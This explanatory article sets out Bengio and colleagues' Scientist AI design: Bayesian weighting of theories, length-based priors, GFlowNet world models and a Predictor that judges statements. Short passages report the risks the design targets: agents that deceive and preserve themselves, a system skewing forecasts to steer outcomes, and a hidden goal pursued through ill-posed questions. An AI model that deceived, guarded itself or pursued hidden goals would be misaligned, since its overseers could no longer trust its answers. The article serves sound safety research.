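# Posteriors over explanatory theories as the core output of a Scientist AI

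## Theories, evidence and predictions in Bayesian terms

Scientist AI is a design for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. They argue that current training methods can lead such agents to learn to deceive and preserve themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who conceived the idea, launched a non-profit called LawZero to build it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). One component generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories, with a weight for each. The design keeps several theories because more than one usually fits the same observations, and a system that relies on only one becomes more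 confident than its evidence allows. Bengio and colleagues imagine two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that a certain action does harm. A system that picks one will either miss the danger or treat it as certain, while a system that keeps both will report a risk in between.

### Bayes' rule for theories

Here, a theory is a hypothesis about how some part of the world produces the data. It is usually a causal model or part of one. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its direct causes and a rule that computes it from those causes and independent noise. "Smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", an example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, is part of a causal model with two variables, whether a person smokes and whether that person develops the disease, and noise that stands for all other influences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*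 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole causal model as a computer program that takes a variable as input and returns its rule. This program has a definite length, which will matter shortly.

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight each theory deserves once the data are in. For a theory $T$ and data $D$,

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

The prior, $P(T)$, is the theory's weight before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid T)$, is the probability of exactly these data if the theory is true. It is easy to confuse with the posterior, $P(T \mid D)$, on the left, which is the probability that the theory is true given the data. A vague theory that allows almost any outcome spreads its probability over many outcomes, so its likelihood is modest whatever happens. A specific theory gets a high likelihood if the data match it and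 a likelihood close to zero if they don't.

The denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories under consideration. It is the same for each theory and only makes the weights sum to one, so it cancels when two theories are compared. Their posterior odds equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. An error that multiplies every theory's likelihood by the same factor also cancels. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a simulated player that learns the rules of a game from its own experience and from advice in ordinary language. Each candidate theory is a program that states the rules, and its weight is the product of a prior, the likelihood of the experience and the likelihood of the advice. The formula for the advice is a poor model of how people talk, but its errors affect the weights only if they differ between theories.

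The prior still needs a source. Scientist AI takes it from an idea of Ray Solomonoff, whom *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) credits with the first description of "algorithmic probability", in 1964. If stating a theory takes $L(T)$ bits (binary digits) in some chosen language, its prior weight is proportional to

$$2^{-L(T)}$$

so that every extra bit halves the weight. One way to picture this is to toss a fair coin for each bit: the chance of spelling out a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of spelling out a particular 11-bit program is half that. The rule is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that do equally well. It also has a technical use. The number of possible programs doubles with each bit of length, and without some such penalty the weights of all the long ones could not add up to a finite total.

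Bengio and colleagues set no limit on the length of a theory, because a limit might exclude the right one. They use a prior that gives long theories little weight, so a long theory becomes probable only if the data strongly support it. Their 2026 paper requires only that every causal model start with a weight above zero, and offers a prior that favours short descriptions as one suitable example. The requirement matters because Bayes' rule multiplies prior weights, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

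### Two theories, one prediction

Suppose there are only two theories. Theory A takes 10 bits to state and theory B takes 13, so the prior odds are $2^3$, or 8 to 1, in favour of A. The data have probability 0.02 if A is true and 0.32 if B is true, a ratio of 16 to 1 in favour of B. Combining the two ratios gives posterior odds of 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, in favour of B.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
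| Length in bits | 10 | 13 |
| Relative prior weight | 8 | 1 |
| Likelihood of the data | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Prior times likelihood | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Posterior weight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of a future event | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The last row holds the two theories' answers to a question about the future. To combine them, the Bayesian approach uses the posterior predictive, the probability of an answer averaged over all theories by their posterior weights. For an answer $Y$ to a question $X$,

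$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Here the weighted average is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, which combines uncertainty about which theory is right with the randomness that remains under each one. The most probable theory, B, gives 0.3 on its own.

The gap matters if the event is harmful. A safety check that blocks any action with a risk above 0.4 would allow this action if it used only B's prediction, but would block it if it used the average. If B is in fact the true theory, averaging would block an action that met the check's standard. But using B alone would treat A as ruled out, even though A has a third of the weight.

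The same rule updates the weights after each new observation. If the event happens, the rule multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This single observation reverses the ranking and raises the probability of another such event to 0.66. If the event does not happen, B's weight rises to about 0.93 and the next prediction drops to 0.34. Someone who had discarded A after the first round of data would still predict 0.3 in both cases.

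*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses Bayesian model averaging, the procedure just described, alongside an approach that looks for the one explanation, or the short list of explanations, with the shortest total message. The message length is the number of bits needed to state the theory plus the number needed to encode the data with the theory's help. Data with probability $p$ under a theory take $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so the total is 10 + 5.6 = 15.6 bits for A and 13 + 1.6 = 14.6 bits for B. B's message is one bit shorter, which is equivalent to B having twice A's weight. The Neural Theorizer, a system in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), similarly explains pairs of observations with small programs, and its training favours the shortest program that is still accurate. A single explanation is easier to read and store than many weighted ones,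 but keeping only B discards the information that A's message was just one bit longer.

The calculation assumes that the theories are mutually exclusive and that the list contains a good one. In a rich language, theories often overlap because many programs can express the same causal model. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the system to learn which programs are equivalent. If the list has no good theory, the formula still makes the weights of A and B add up to one. A third theory, 12 bits long and giving the data probability 0.64, would have four times the weight of B, but the original figures contain no sign that it is missing. For this reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against treating a high posterior as proof that a model is adequate, and recommends checking separately whether the favoured theory could have produced the data at all.

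### Why nobody can compute the sum

With two theories, the calculation is easy to do by hand. It becomes difficult when theories include latent variables, which must be inferred because nobody observes them directly. Examples include the cause of a symptom, and the truth of a claim when the only thing on record is that somebody made it. An ambitious theory contains many latent variables, and most questions do not mention them.

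Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to show what follows. Given that it is raining, the probability that the grass is wet is easy to work out. The reverse question, how probable rain is given that the grass is wet, is much harder, because the answer depends on everything else that could have wet the grass: snow, sleet, somebody turning on the sprinklers, and all their combinations. If $u$ stands for one complete setting of these unstated variables, the calculation is

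$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{\sum_{u} P(\text{rain}, u, \text{wet})}{\sum_{u} P(\text{rain}, u, \text{wet}) + \sum_{u} P(\text{no rain}, u, \text{wet})}$$

Marginalization means summing over all possible values of the variables that a question leaves out. Two unstated yes-or-no variables have 4 possible settings, thirty have more than a billion, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The structure of a problem allows shortcuts in special cases, but we cannot rely on them in a model meant to cover medicine, weather and human behaviour.

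The sum over theories has the same problem. There are 8,192 strings of 13 bits, and a theory of practical interest is likely to need thousands of bits. Each candidate also needs a likelihood. Because a theory describes only some aspects of the world and the data record only some others, computing that likelihood usually means marginalizing again, which puts a second huge sum inside the first. A traditional way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move randomly through the possibilities and spend more time among the probable ones. Bengio and colleagues expect these methods to be slow and inaccurate here, in particular because a random walk has difficulty moving from one group of good explanations to another.

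The Scientist AI proposal uses amortized inference, which trains a neural network once to approximate the sums over theories. Each later question then takes a quick pass through the network instead of a long calculation. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the network was trained, but more computation should bring them closer to the exact ones.

A language model also answers quickly after one long period of training, but it is trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It reads text, mostly written by people, and adjusts its internal settings to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. LawZero points out that these probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, not how likely a claim is to be true. Given the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", Scientist AI should return a number such as 0.05 for the chance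 of rain, whereas a language model directly outputs probabilities for the words that might follow the sentence. A language model also divides probability between phrasings such as "expect rain" and "expect wet weather", even when they describe the same afternoon.

A system can predict the next symbol in a sequence by weighing theories. Solomonoff's scheme does this by averaging over weighted programs, so its prediction is a posterior predictive distribution. A Scientist AI must also make its theories explicit and attach its probabilities to statements about the world.

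### A prior that depends on the language

The lengths of 10 and 13 bits in the example depend on the language used to write the theories. Suppose another language has no short word for a concept that B relies on, so B takes 16 bits while A still takes 10. The prior odds of A to B become 64 to 1, the posterior weights become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the probability of the future event moves from 0.5 to 0.78, even though the data and each theory's claims about the world are unchanged.

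Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over the choice of description language. In Solomonoff's theory, the language is that of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros has the shortest program, with a "gruesome" one, on which a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler. After an initial run of zeros, the two machines lead to different predictions of the next digit, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either machine. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) argues that, for any finite set of hypotheses, the relative prior weights depend entirely on the description language, and that the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data.

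The usual reply is that enough data will outweigh the effect of any fixed choice of language. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so changing the language can alter the length of a theory by only a limited number of bits, while the evidence keeps growing. This is consistent with the result about finite data, because for any fixed set of data someone can still construct a language perverse enough to outweigh it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and suggests putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of scientific knowledge, before the new data so that the sequence is never short.

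That is a fair defence for a system that would learn from an enormous body of text and measurements, but it works better for some questions than for others. If two theories give the same probability to everything observed so far, their likelihood ratio is 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds, no matter how much data has come in. They may still disagree about an event that has no precedent. Such disagreements are likely to affect some questions about rare or novel harms, which a safety system most needs to get right, and the answers would then depend partly on the language someone chose for writing the theories.

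Spreading prior probability over many languages still requires an arbitrary choice of how much weight to give each one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* adds a second layer of weights, on the machines that define the languages, and finds that including every universal machine yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Bengio and colleagues (2025) call the choice of language an important question and leave open whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough about which theories it considers.

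## The 2025 design, which derives answers from weighted theories

Nobody can compute the sums over theories exactly, so the February 2025 proposal approximates them with two neural networks, a world model that generates the theories and an inference machine that answers the questions. Bengio and colleagues took this division from science, where researchers first work out how something behaves and then make predictions from that understanding. Two months later, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk for a general audience, Bengio (2025) compared the second step to compiling a program, in that it turns hypotheses about the world into an ability to answer questions.

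### From data to answers

The world model takes observations, such as text and experimental results, and produces theories at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. In the earlier example, a well-trained world model would output theory B about twice as often as theory A. Each output describes part of a causal model: which variables matter, what values they have, and which of them directly cause which others. For example, one output might be that it rained last night, that the sprinklers were off, and that rain and sprinklers both directly cause wet grass.

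To train the world model, Bengio and colleagues suggest generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio's laboratory in Montreal developed. A GFlowNet builds an object in small steps and learns to choose the steps so that each finished object appears with a probability proportional to some score. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, an earlier blog post that already separates the two jobs, give the example of a molecule that the network assembles by repeatedly picking a location and adding one atom. For theories, the score is the prior times the likelihood. In the simplest case, where there is only one order in which to write a theory down, training tries to bring the following quantity to zero for every theory $T$:

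$$\left(\log Z + \log Q(T) - \log\left[P(D \mid T)\,P(T)\right]\right)^2$$

Here $Q(T)$ is the probability that the network generates $T$, and $Z$ is a single number that the network learns at the same time. If the quantity is zero for all theories, $Q(T)$ equals the score of $T$ divided by $Z$. The probabilities must add up to one, so $Z$ equals the sum of all the scores, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Theories A and B have scores of 0.16 and 0.32, so $Z$ is 0.48 and the weights are the familiar 1/3 and 2/3. The network learns these values from one theory at a time, without anyone adding up the scores of all possible theories.

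Most generative AI learns from finished examples, such as photographs or documents. No collection of correct theories with correct weights exists, so this training relies on scoring each theory after the network proposes it.

The inference machine takes a question $X$ and a candidate answer $Y$, and returns the probability of $Y$ given $X$. It can learn to do this from synthetic data, which are examples generated by simulating the theories instead of observing the world. Suppose that, under one theory, it rains on 20% of mornings, rain leaves the grass wet 90% of the time, and something else, such as a sprinkler, wets it on 10% of dry mornings. A typical simulation of 1,000 mornings would have 200 with rain, 180 of them with wet grass, and 800 without rain, 80 of them with wet grass. Of the 260 mornings with wet grass, 180 had rain, so the probability of rain given wet grass is about 0.69.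 Simulating effects from causes is easy, and the results can also be used to estimate the probability of a cause given its effect. Each simulated morning already includes a particular setting of the sprinkler and other unstated causes, so this estimate doesn't require a separate sum over them.

Uncertainty about theories enters in the same way. If the world model supplies theories for 900 simulated cases, about 300 will use A and 600 will use B. The event in the earlier example has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, so it will happen in about 270 + 180 = 450 cases, or half of them, which matches the posterior predictive of 0.5 from the previous section. A network that learns to match these frequencies therefore averages over the theories without needing a list of them. For a question conditioned on B being true, only B's 600 cases count, so the answer is 0.3.

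Most questions will have few or no exact matches in the simulations, so the network has to generalize from similar cases. Real data can supplement the synthetic examples, for instance in tasks where the network completes texts and images. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer.

The two networks depend on each other during training. The inference machine learns from theories weighted by the world model, but the world model needs a theory's likelihood to score it. That likelihood is a difficult sum, which Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate. An error in the inference machine can therefore change the weights of the theories from which it learns.

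### Statements, unique answers and hidden causes

The design requires theories and queries to consist of logical statements, written in ordinary or formal language. Each statement is true or false, so the system can combine the probabilities of several statements in an argument. If the first statement has a probability of 0.9, and the second has a probability of 0.8 when the first is true, the probability that both are true is 0.72.

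Each query must also have one correct probability. Bengio and colleagues call it correct "according to the world model", so it depends on the data, the prior and the language in which the theories are written. They want a unique answer mainly for safety. An AI with several equally acceptable answers could choose among them for their effects, for example by giving the election forecast that would help bring about a particular result. A training objective with only one correct answer removes that choice. But a real network will only approximate that answer, and they treat the remaining error as a problem for further research.

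Finally, explanations may use latent variables. In his talk, Bengio describes a person in a job interview who says "I agree with you". The record shows that the person said this, but whether they really agree is a latent variable. Their wish to get the job is another, and it would explain the words equally well. The inference machine should be able to give a probability that the person really agrees. It should also be able to give probabilities for possible causes of an observation and for events that have not happened yet. Because the theories are causal, a user can also ask about hypothetical situations, such as what would happen if someone deleted the AI's answer before anyone read it.

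### Short rules and hard questions

Language models learn to predict text without forming explicit hypotheses about what produced it, an approach known as model-free learning. Bengio and colleagues prefer a model-based approach because they think describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. Their main example is the board game Go. Its nine rules fit on one page of code, but no computer can play it perfectly, and playing at the level of a champion takes a large neural network. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but using them to predict the properties of a molecule requires computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks.

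According to Bengio and Hu, the two jobs also need networks of different sizes. A world model should be compact, because a large network trained on limited data can fit chance patterns that don't hold elsewhere. An inference machine should be as large as possible, because a larger network can approximate a harder calculation. A language model uses a single network for both jobs, and Bengio and Hu suspect that this makes its implicit picture of the world more complicated than necessary.

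Splitting the jobs should reduce the need for real data. Under the prior from the previous section, a theory that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts with a weight about a million times smaller. If each new observation is twice as probable under the longer theory as under its rival, 20 observations make up the difference. The amount of real data needed therefore depends on the length of the leading theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that this amount is far less than a network would need to learn the answers directly from examples. Once the theories are known, simulation can supply as many training examples as computing power allows.

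In Go, a program that learns only from the games of human experts will play like a strong human. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human because it could also learn from games it generated from the rules. Simulations can also include situations that are rare in recorded data but matter for safety, and developers of self-driving cars already use them for this purpose.

The 20 observations in this calculation had to distinguish between the two theories. Bengio and colleagues accordingly write that a small number of "well-chosen" experiments could determine the laws of physics, and they propose a method for choosing them. The system samples many combinations of a possible experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts, and uses them to estimate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty about the theories. Another network then proposes the more informative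 experiments, and people carry them out. Bengio acknowledges in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that, without experiments, several causal models can fit even an unlimited amount of recorded data.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less text, and that Wikipedia, or even the whole scientific literature, is small compared with a language model's training data. These comparisons support the argument less well than Go does. A textbook's length shows how much space it takes to state a theory, but is a poor guide to how many measurements and failed ideas came before it. The paper presents the general pattern, that a model of the world needs less computation than its use, as something that seems true and "probably has an explanation".

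### When the rules have to be learned

The Go example leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is learning the rules. A programmer can type in the rules of Go, and every simulated game will then obey them. A Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of the world from data before it could simulate anything, because nobody can supply them by hand.

Bengio and colleagues concede that model-based methods are state of the art in games and simulated environments, where the model is given, but have generally done less well where it must be learned. They suggest that earlier world models were not rich enough and that researchers lacked efficient ways to handle latent variables. Neural network methods might now provide them, but in early 2025 nobody had, to their knowledge, tried these algorithms at the scale of the largest AI systems. GFlowNets had generated causal models for particular domains,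 with theories short enough for a fairly small network to produce.

The history of world models gives some reason for caution. Quanta Magazine describes SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a simulated table. Its handcrafted model could not scale up to more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks had given up on explicit world models. Deep learning later revived the idea, with networks that learned approximations of their training environments and used them for narrow tasks. This is progress on the problem of writing the rules by hand, but it is far from a model that could cover medicine, politics and the behaviour of other AI systems. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* never explicitly defines the scope of its world model, which may therefore include people's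 social and mental lives. A guardrail that estimates harm to people would surely need to model some of this, and no known set of rules describes it as the nine rules of Go describe the game.

A mistake in the learned rules carries over into all the synthetic data. Suppose that sprinklers and other causes wet the grass on 30% of dry mornings, instead of the 10% in the theory above. The correct probability of rain given wet grass is then about 0.43, but a network that learns from the faulty theory will return 0.69. Training it on a billion more simulated mornings will only make it return 0.69 more reliably. The danger grows when a system searches a model for the best plan, because the search tends to find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", opportunities that exist in the model but not in reality.

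The proposed remedy is to keep many theories. If some theories put the rate at 10% and others at 30%, the simulations will contain both, and the answer will reflect that uncertainty. This should help with errors on which the plausible theories disagree, but not with errors they all share, which seem likely in a field with little data or poorly chosen variables. The claim that simulation reduces the need for real data is therefore well supported for worlds with known rules. In the real world, it depends on whether the world model can find good theories, which the Go example cannot show.

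### More computation brings answers closer to one value

With more computation, the design's answers should approach the correct probabilities, which Bengio and colleagues consider crucial for safety. This is because the GFlowNet objective reaches zero for every theory only if each theory is generated with exactly its posterior probability. Similarly, summing out everything that a question leaves unstated gives only one distribution for the inference machine. A larger network and longer training can both reduce the remaining error, and the supply of synthetic examples does not run out. By contrast, the accuracy of a network that imitates human answers depends on how many human answers there are.

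This convergence needs no further data. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the requirement as "only" an unlimited amount of computation (quotation marks in the original) and lists efficient estimation of the posterior as an open problem.

With more computation, the answers converge to the posterior predictive for the data at hand. In the example of theories A and B, unlimited computation would still give 0.5, and only a new observation could change that answer. In announcing the paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise say that more computation improves the approximation, while more informative data reduce the uncertainty that the probabilities express.

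A guarantee about the limit also doesn't establish how close a real system will get to it. The paper gives no rate of convergence, so doubling the computation might halve the error or barely change it. The objective must be zero for every theory, including those the generator never finds, but training can only check the theories it visits. The proof of a unique solution also takes the likelihood of each theory as given. In practice, the inference machine has to estimate that likelihood, so the world model may be learning to match the wrong scores very accurately.

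For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues want to estimate how far off each answer may be and put a confidence interval around it, rather than rely on convergence alone. They call this computational uncertainty, since more computation could reduce it. If a guardrail rejects actions with a risk of harm above 5%, and the network estimates the risk at 4% with an interval from 2% to 7%, a cautious operator would block the action. The system could also spend more time on a difficult question, generating short explanations that narrow the interval before it answers. AlphaGo similarly combines its network's quick estimates with a search through possible continuations.

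Bengio and colleagues contrast their design with language models, which in their view become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation. They are comparing the observed behaviour of language models with a mathematical property of a system that nobody had yet built at scale. This comparison is a reason to try the design, but we cannot infer from it how a large Scientist AI would behave after a finite amount of training.

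### Questions with impossible premises

The claim that each question has a unique answer has an exception, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X, Y)}{P(X)}$$

If the premise $X$ has zero probability, then so does $X$ and $Y$ together, and the probability of $Y$ given $X$ is 0/0. For example, a question might concern the chance of recovery for a patient who has never taken a certain drug and who took it yesterday. No simulated case contains such a patient, so training can't penalize any answer, and 0.01 and 0.99 satisfy the objective equally well. Similarly, in logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The world model has the same weakness when the data have zero probability under every theory.

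Questions with impossible premises are a more serious problem for a Scientist AI than for an ordinary forecasting tool, which could simply return nonsense. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on the system having no freedom in its choice of output. If the network had somehow acquired a hidden goal, it could pursue that goal in its answers to these questions without doing worse on its training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that a guardrail detect and reject such questions.

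Answers can also be unreliable when the premise is possible but extremely improbable. Suppose a premise has a probability of one in a million, and the premise and the answer together have a probability of 0.2 in a million. The probability of the answer given the premise is then 0.2. If the estimate of the joint probability is too high by only half a millionth, the result becomes 0.7. Simulations will rarely include such a premise, so the network also has few examples to learn from. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result.

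This rule is hard to reconcile with some of the intended uses. A guardrail has to evaluate new technologies and unusual plans, but a detailed description of an unprecedented situation will have a very low probability even if it is coherent. Adding harmless details lowers the probability further, so a fixed threshold could reject a question merely for being specific. Rejection is safe when the system is deciding whether to block an action, because the action then does not go ahead, but it leaves a researcher or a doctor without an answer.

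The hypothetical questions meant to keep the AI from influencing the world can also have undefined answers. Asking for a forecast on the assumption that nobody will read it prevents the forecast from becoming self-fulfilling, but the answer is undefined if the training data rule out that assumption. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to check whether revealing an answer might cause harm, without changing the answer.

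### Why chemistry can outrank quantum physics

Limited computation affects which theories the system favours. Quantum physics can in principle explain the behaviour of molecules, and its equations are short, so it should have a high posterior weight. Chemistry uses approximations that hold only in certain conditions. Yet Bengio and colleagues expect the system to rely on chemistry for large molecules, because it cannot compute what quantum physics predicts for them.

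This happens because the inference machine can underestimate the likelihood of a very detailed theory. Such a theory gives a high probability to only a few configurations of the observed variables, and if the machine lacks the computation to find them, its estimate will be too low. Suppose the two theories have equal priors, and the measured properties of a large molecule have a true likelihood of 0.8 under quantum physics and 0.2 under chemistry. Exact weights would favour quantum physics by 4 to 1. If the machine finds only a hundredth of the probability under quantum physics, its estimate is 0.008, while its estimate for chemistry, which is easier to calculate, is still 0.2. The approximate weights then favour chemistry by 25 to 1. For a small molecule, the machine could handle both calculations, and quantum physics would still have the higher weight.

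For the same reason, biology takes over from chemistry for cells and organisms. Biological concepts predict only fairly abstract properties of an organism, but they make those predictions computationally feasible. The system would therefore keep physics, chemistry and biology and weight them differently in different domains, much as scientists do.

This is an attractive result, because a system that used quantum physics for every question would be useless, but it changes what the weights mean. Bayes' rule as set out earlier assumes that the theories are rivals and one of them is true, whereas chemistry is largely an approximation to quantum physics. A weight of 25 to 1 in favour of chemistry therefore measures how well the system can predict with each theory in that domain, given the computation it has. It does not mean that quantum physics is probably false. With more computation, weight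 should move back towards quantum physics.

An error in the likelihoods cancels if it affects all theories equally, but this error is larger for theories that take more computation to use. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a theory with a hidden agenda, such as a long plan for taking control, would need extra computation for planning and would lose accuracy elsewhere. However, the penalty depends only on the amount of computation, so the system could also give too little weight to a true theory about a complicated route to disaster, which might take just as much computation to work out.

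### Fine-tuning now, training from scratch later

The full design would take years of research, and nobody knows how soon AI agents might become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore plan to work on a quick version and an ambitious version in parallel, so that the best available result is ready whenever it is needed.

The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower task. The model would learn to generate short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about a statement, and to translate a passage of text into logical statements with probabilities. The first application is a guardrail for another AI. It would consider several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is too high. Starting from an existing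 model saves a lot of work, and Bengio says in his talk that his group uses leading models that have been released openly. Language models may also be good at proposing hypotheses, since people often write about causes and reasons.

The long-term plan is to train the whole system from scratch with the Bayesian objective and with synthetic data from the world model. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid starting from a model that imitates people, because it could bring human goals and a tendency to deceive with it. They also want to avoid reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize rewards. The stronger claims about safety apply only to a system trained this way. A guardrail built on a language model may inherit the faults that Bengio and colleagues criticize, and they describe it as "not perfectly reliable".

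A system trained from scratch would also have to relearn the knowledge of language and the world that existing models already contain, under an objective that nobody has tested at that scale. The paper does not estimate the resources this would take. The 2026 revision by Bengio and colleagues still aims to assign probabilities to statements, but it reorganizes the components so that an Explainer proposes statements and a Predictor judges them. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* summarizes this arrangement as a generator controlled by a neutral estimator.

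## The 2026 design, in which a Predictor judges statements from an Explainer

In the 2025 design, a theory's weight was how often the world model generated it, so a badly trained world model could distort every answer. In the design from the July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the Explainer only suggests statements that may help with a question, and a neural network called the Predictor estimates how probable each one is.

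In the earlier example, theories A and B have weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and give a future event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If a faulty world model generates A in 90% of its samples, an inference machine that learns from those samples will answer 0.84 instead of the correct 0.5. An Explainer could propose A just as often without skewing the answer, because the Predictor would still give A a probability of 1/3 each time. In this design, the answer depends on whether the Predictor has learned the right probabilities.

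### Theories as true-or-false variables

The new design describes the world with statement-variables. Each is a true-or-false variable named by a sentence that asserts a definite property of the world, in ordinary language, mathematics or code. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names one, although nobody knows its value yet. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" do not, because neither can be true or false. Adding context makes them valid names, as in "Yoshua uttered Hello!" or "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Queries can apply "not" and "and" to statements, which is enough to express any logical combination of them.

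The training data, $D_n$, are a list of $n$ statements that somebody has observed to be true. Conditioning the prior $P_0$ on this list gives the posterior that the Predictor should learn:

$$P_n(\,\cdot\,) = P_0(\,\cdot \mid D_n)$$

The model assigns a probability to every combination of truth values. It also has a variable for each observation that identifies which statement entered the list, because what people record can depend on what happened. For example, newspapers are more likely to report a train that crashes than one that arrives safely.

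The Predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$. The estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1, although the posterior can equal 0 or 1 when the data settle a question.

Bengio and colleagues also represent theories as variables. For each causal model $W$, again treated as a program, they add a true-or-false variable with the same name, which equals 1 only if all the equations the program produces hold. A theory's weight is then $P_n(W = 1)$, the probability that the theory is true.

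With this definition, the weights no longer have to add up to one. Two programs can express the same causal model, in which case their variables always have the same value. If the model has a probability of 0.6, the weights of its two programs add up to 1.2. The same can happen with programs that differ in substance. For example, an object's mass in kilograms may determine its mass in pounds in one program, while in another the direction is reversed. Both programs hold in every possible world, so no data can distinguish them. These weights therefore cannot simply replace the ones in the posterior predictive formula, which assumes that exactly one theory on the list is true. $P_n$ avoids this problem because it assigns probabilities to whole states of the world, and each program either holds or fails in each state.

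The weight of a complete theory is harder to obtain from the system than to define. The Predictor's queries have a limited length and consist of ordinary statements, which do not include the variables for causal models. Bengio and colleagues note that the query language could be extended to include these variables, but they do not do so. A user can ask about part of a theory, since a sentence such as "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" is a valid statement. In practice, users would see the posterior over theories one claim at a time, rather than as a list of complete theories with their weights.

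### Separating what people say from what is true

$D_n$ must contain only true statements, but much of what people write is false, or neither true nor false. Contextualization rewrites raw text so that it can enter the dataset. It puts each record into one of two forms, which have different syntax so that the network can easily distinguish them.

A factual observation gives a measured value, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the place and date. For example, the pipeline would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This record is true even if the claim is false. Communication acts are the default, and Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that factual records would be a much smaller category. He would use the same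 raw data as today's language models and change only how they are presented to the network.

LawZero asks what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on this text would learn to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make the problem worse. In the contextualized dataset, each copy records that somebody made the claim. The system learns more about the people who say such things, but need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

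The choice between the two forms matters because conditioning on a statement gives it a posterior probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. One of LawZero's factual statements is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. If a faulty instrument produced this figure, the wrong temperature would still have probability 1. Conditioning instead on "the weather station reported 55.9°F" would leave the true temperature uncertain. Bengio and colleagues expect such mistakes to be rare and suggest checking data quality and being more cautious in risky uses.

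The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is also unclear. The paper's example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is an extremely well-supported theory but not exactly a measurement, a computation or a proof. LawZero likewise counts the sentence about smoking and lung cancer as factual. Yet Bengio and colleagues want published scientific theories to enter as communication acts, so that the system can weigh them against the evidence without accepting the current consensus. They let the designers of the pipeline give some scientific statements factual status, so those designers would have to decide which parts of science the system must treat as certain.

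### Every claim becomes a hypothesis

A network could predict communication acts well by learning who tends to say what, without estimating whether any of it is true. To prevent this, the design requires the Explainer to include "$x$ is true" among the latent statements it proposes whenever a query involves a source asserting $x$. Training then has to produce a probability for the claim itself, even in fields such as history and psychology, where there are few measurements to learn from. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, the network does not have to accept the claim as true.

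Suppose the claim that a factory is polluting a river has a prior probability of 0.2. An inspector would report pollution with a probability of 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. Her report of pollution multiplies the odds by 6, from 1 to 4 to 6 to 4, which raises the probability to 0.6. A campaign group then publishes a thousand posts blaming the factory. The group would be equally likely to publish them if the claim were false, so the probability stays at 0.6. A system that mistook two of the posts for independent inspections would raise the probability to 0.98.

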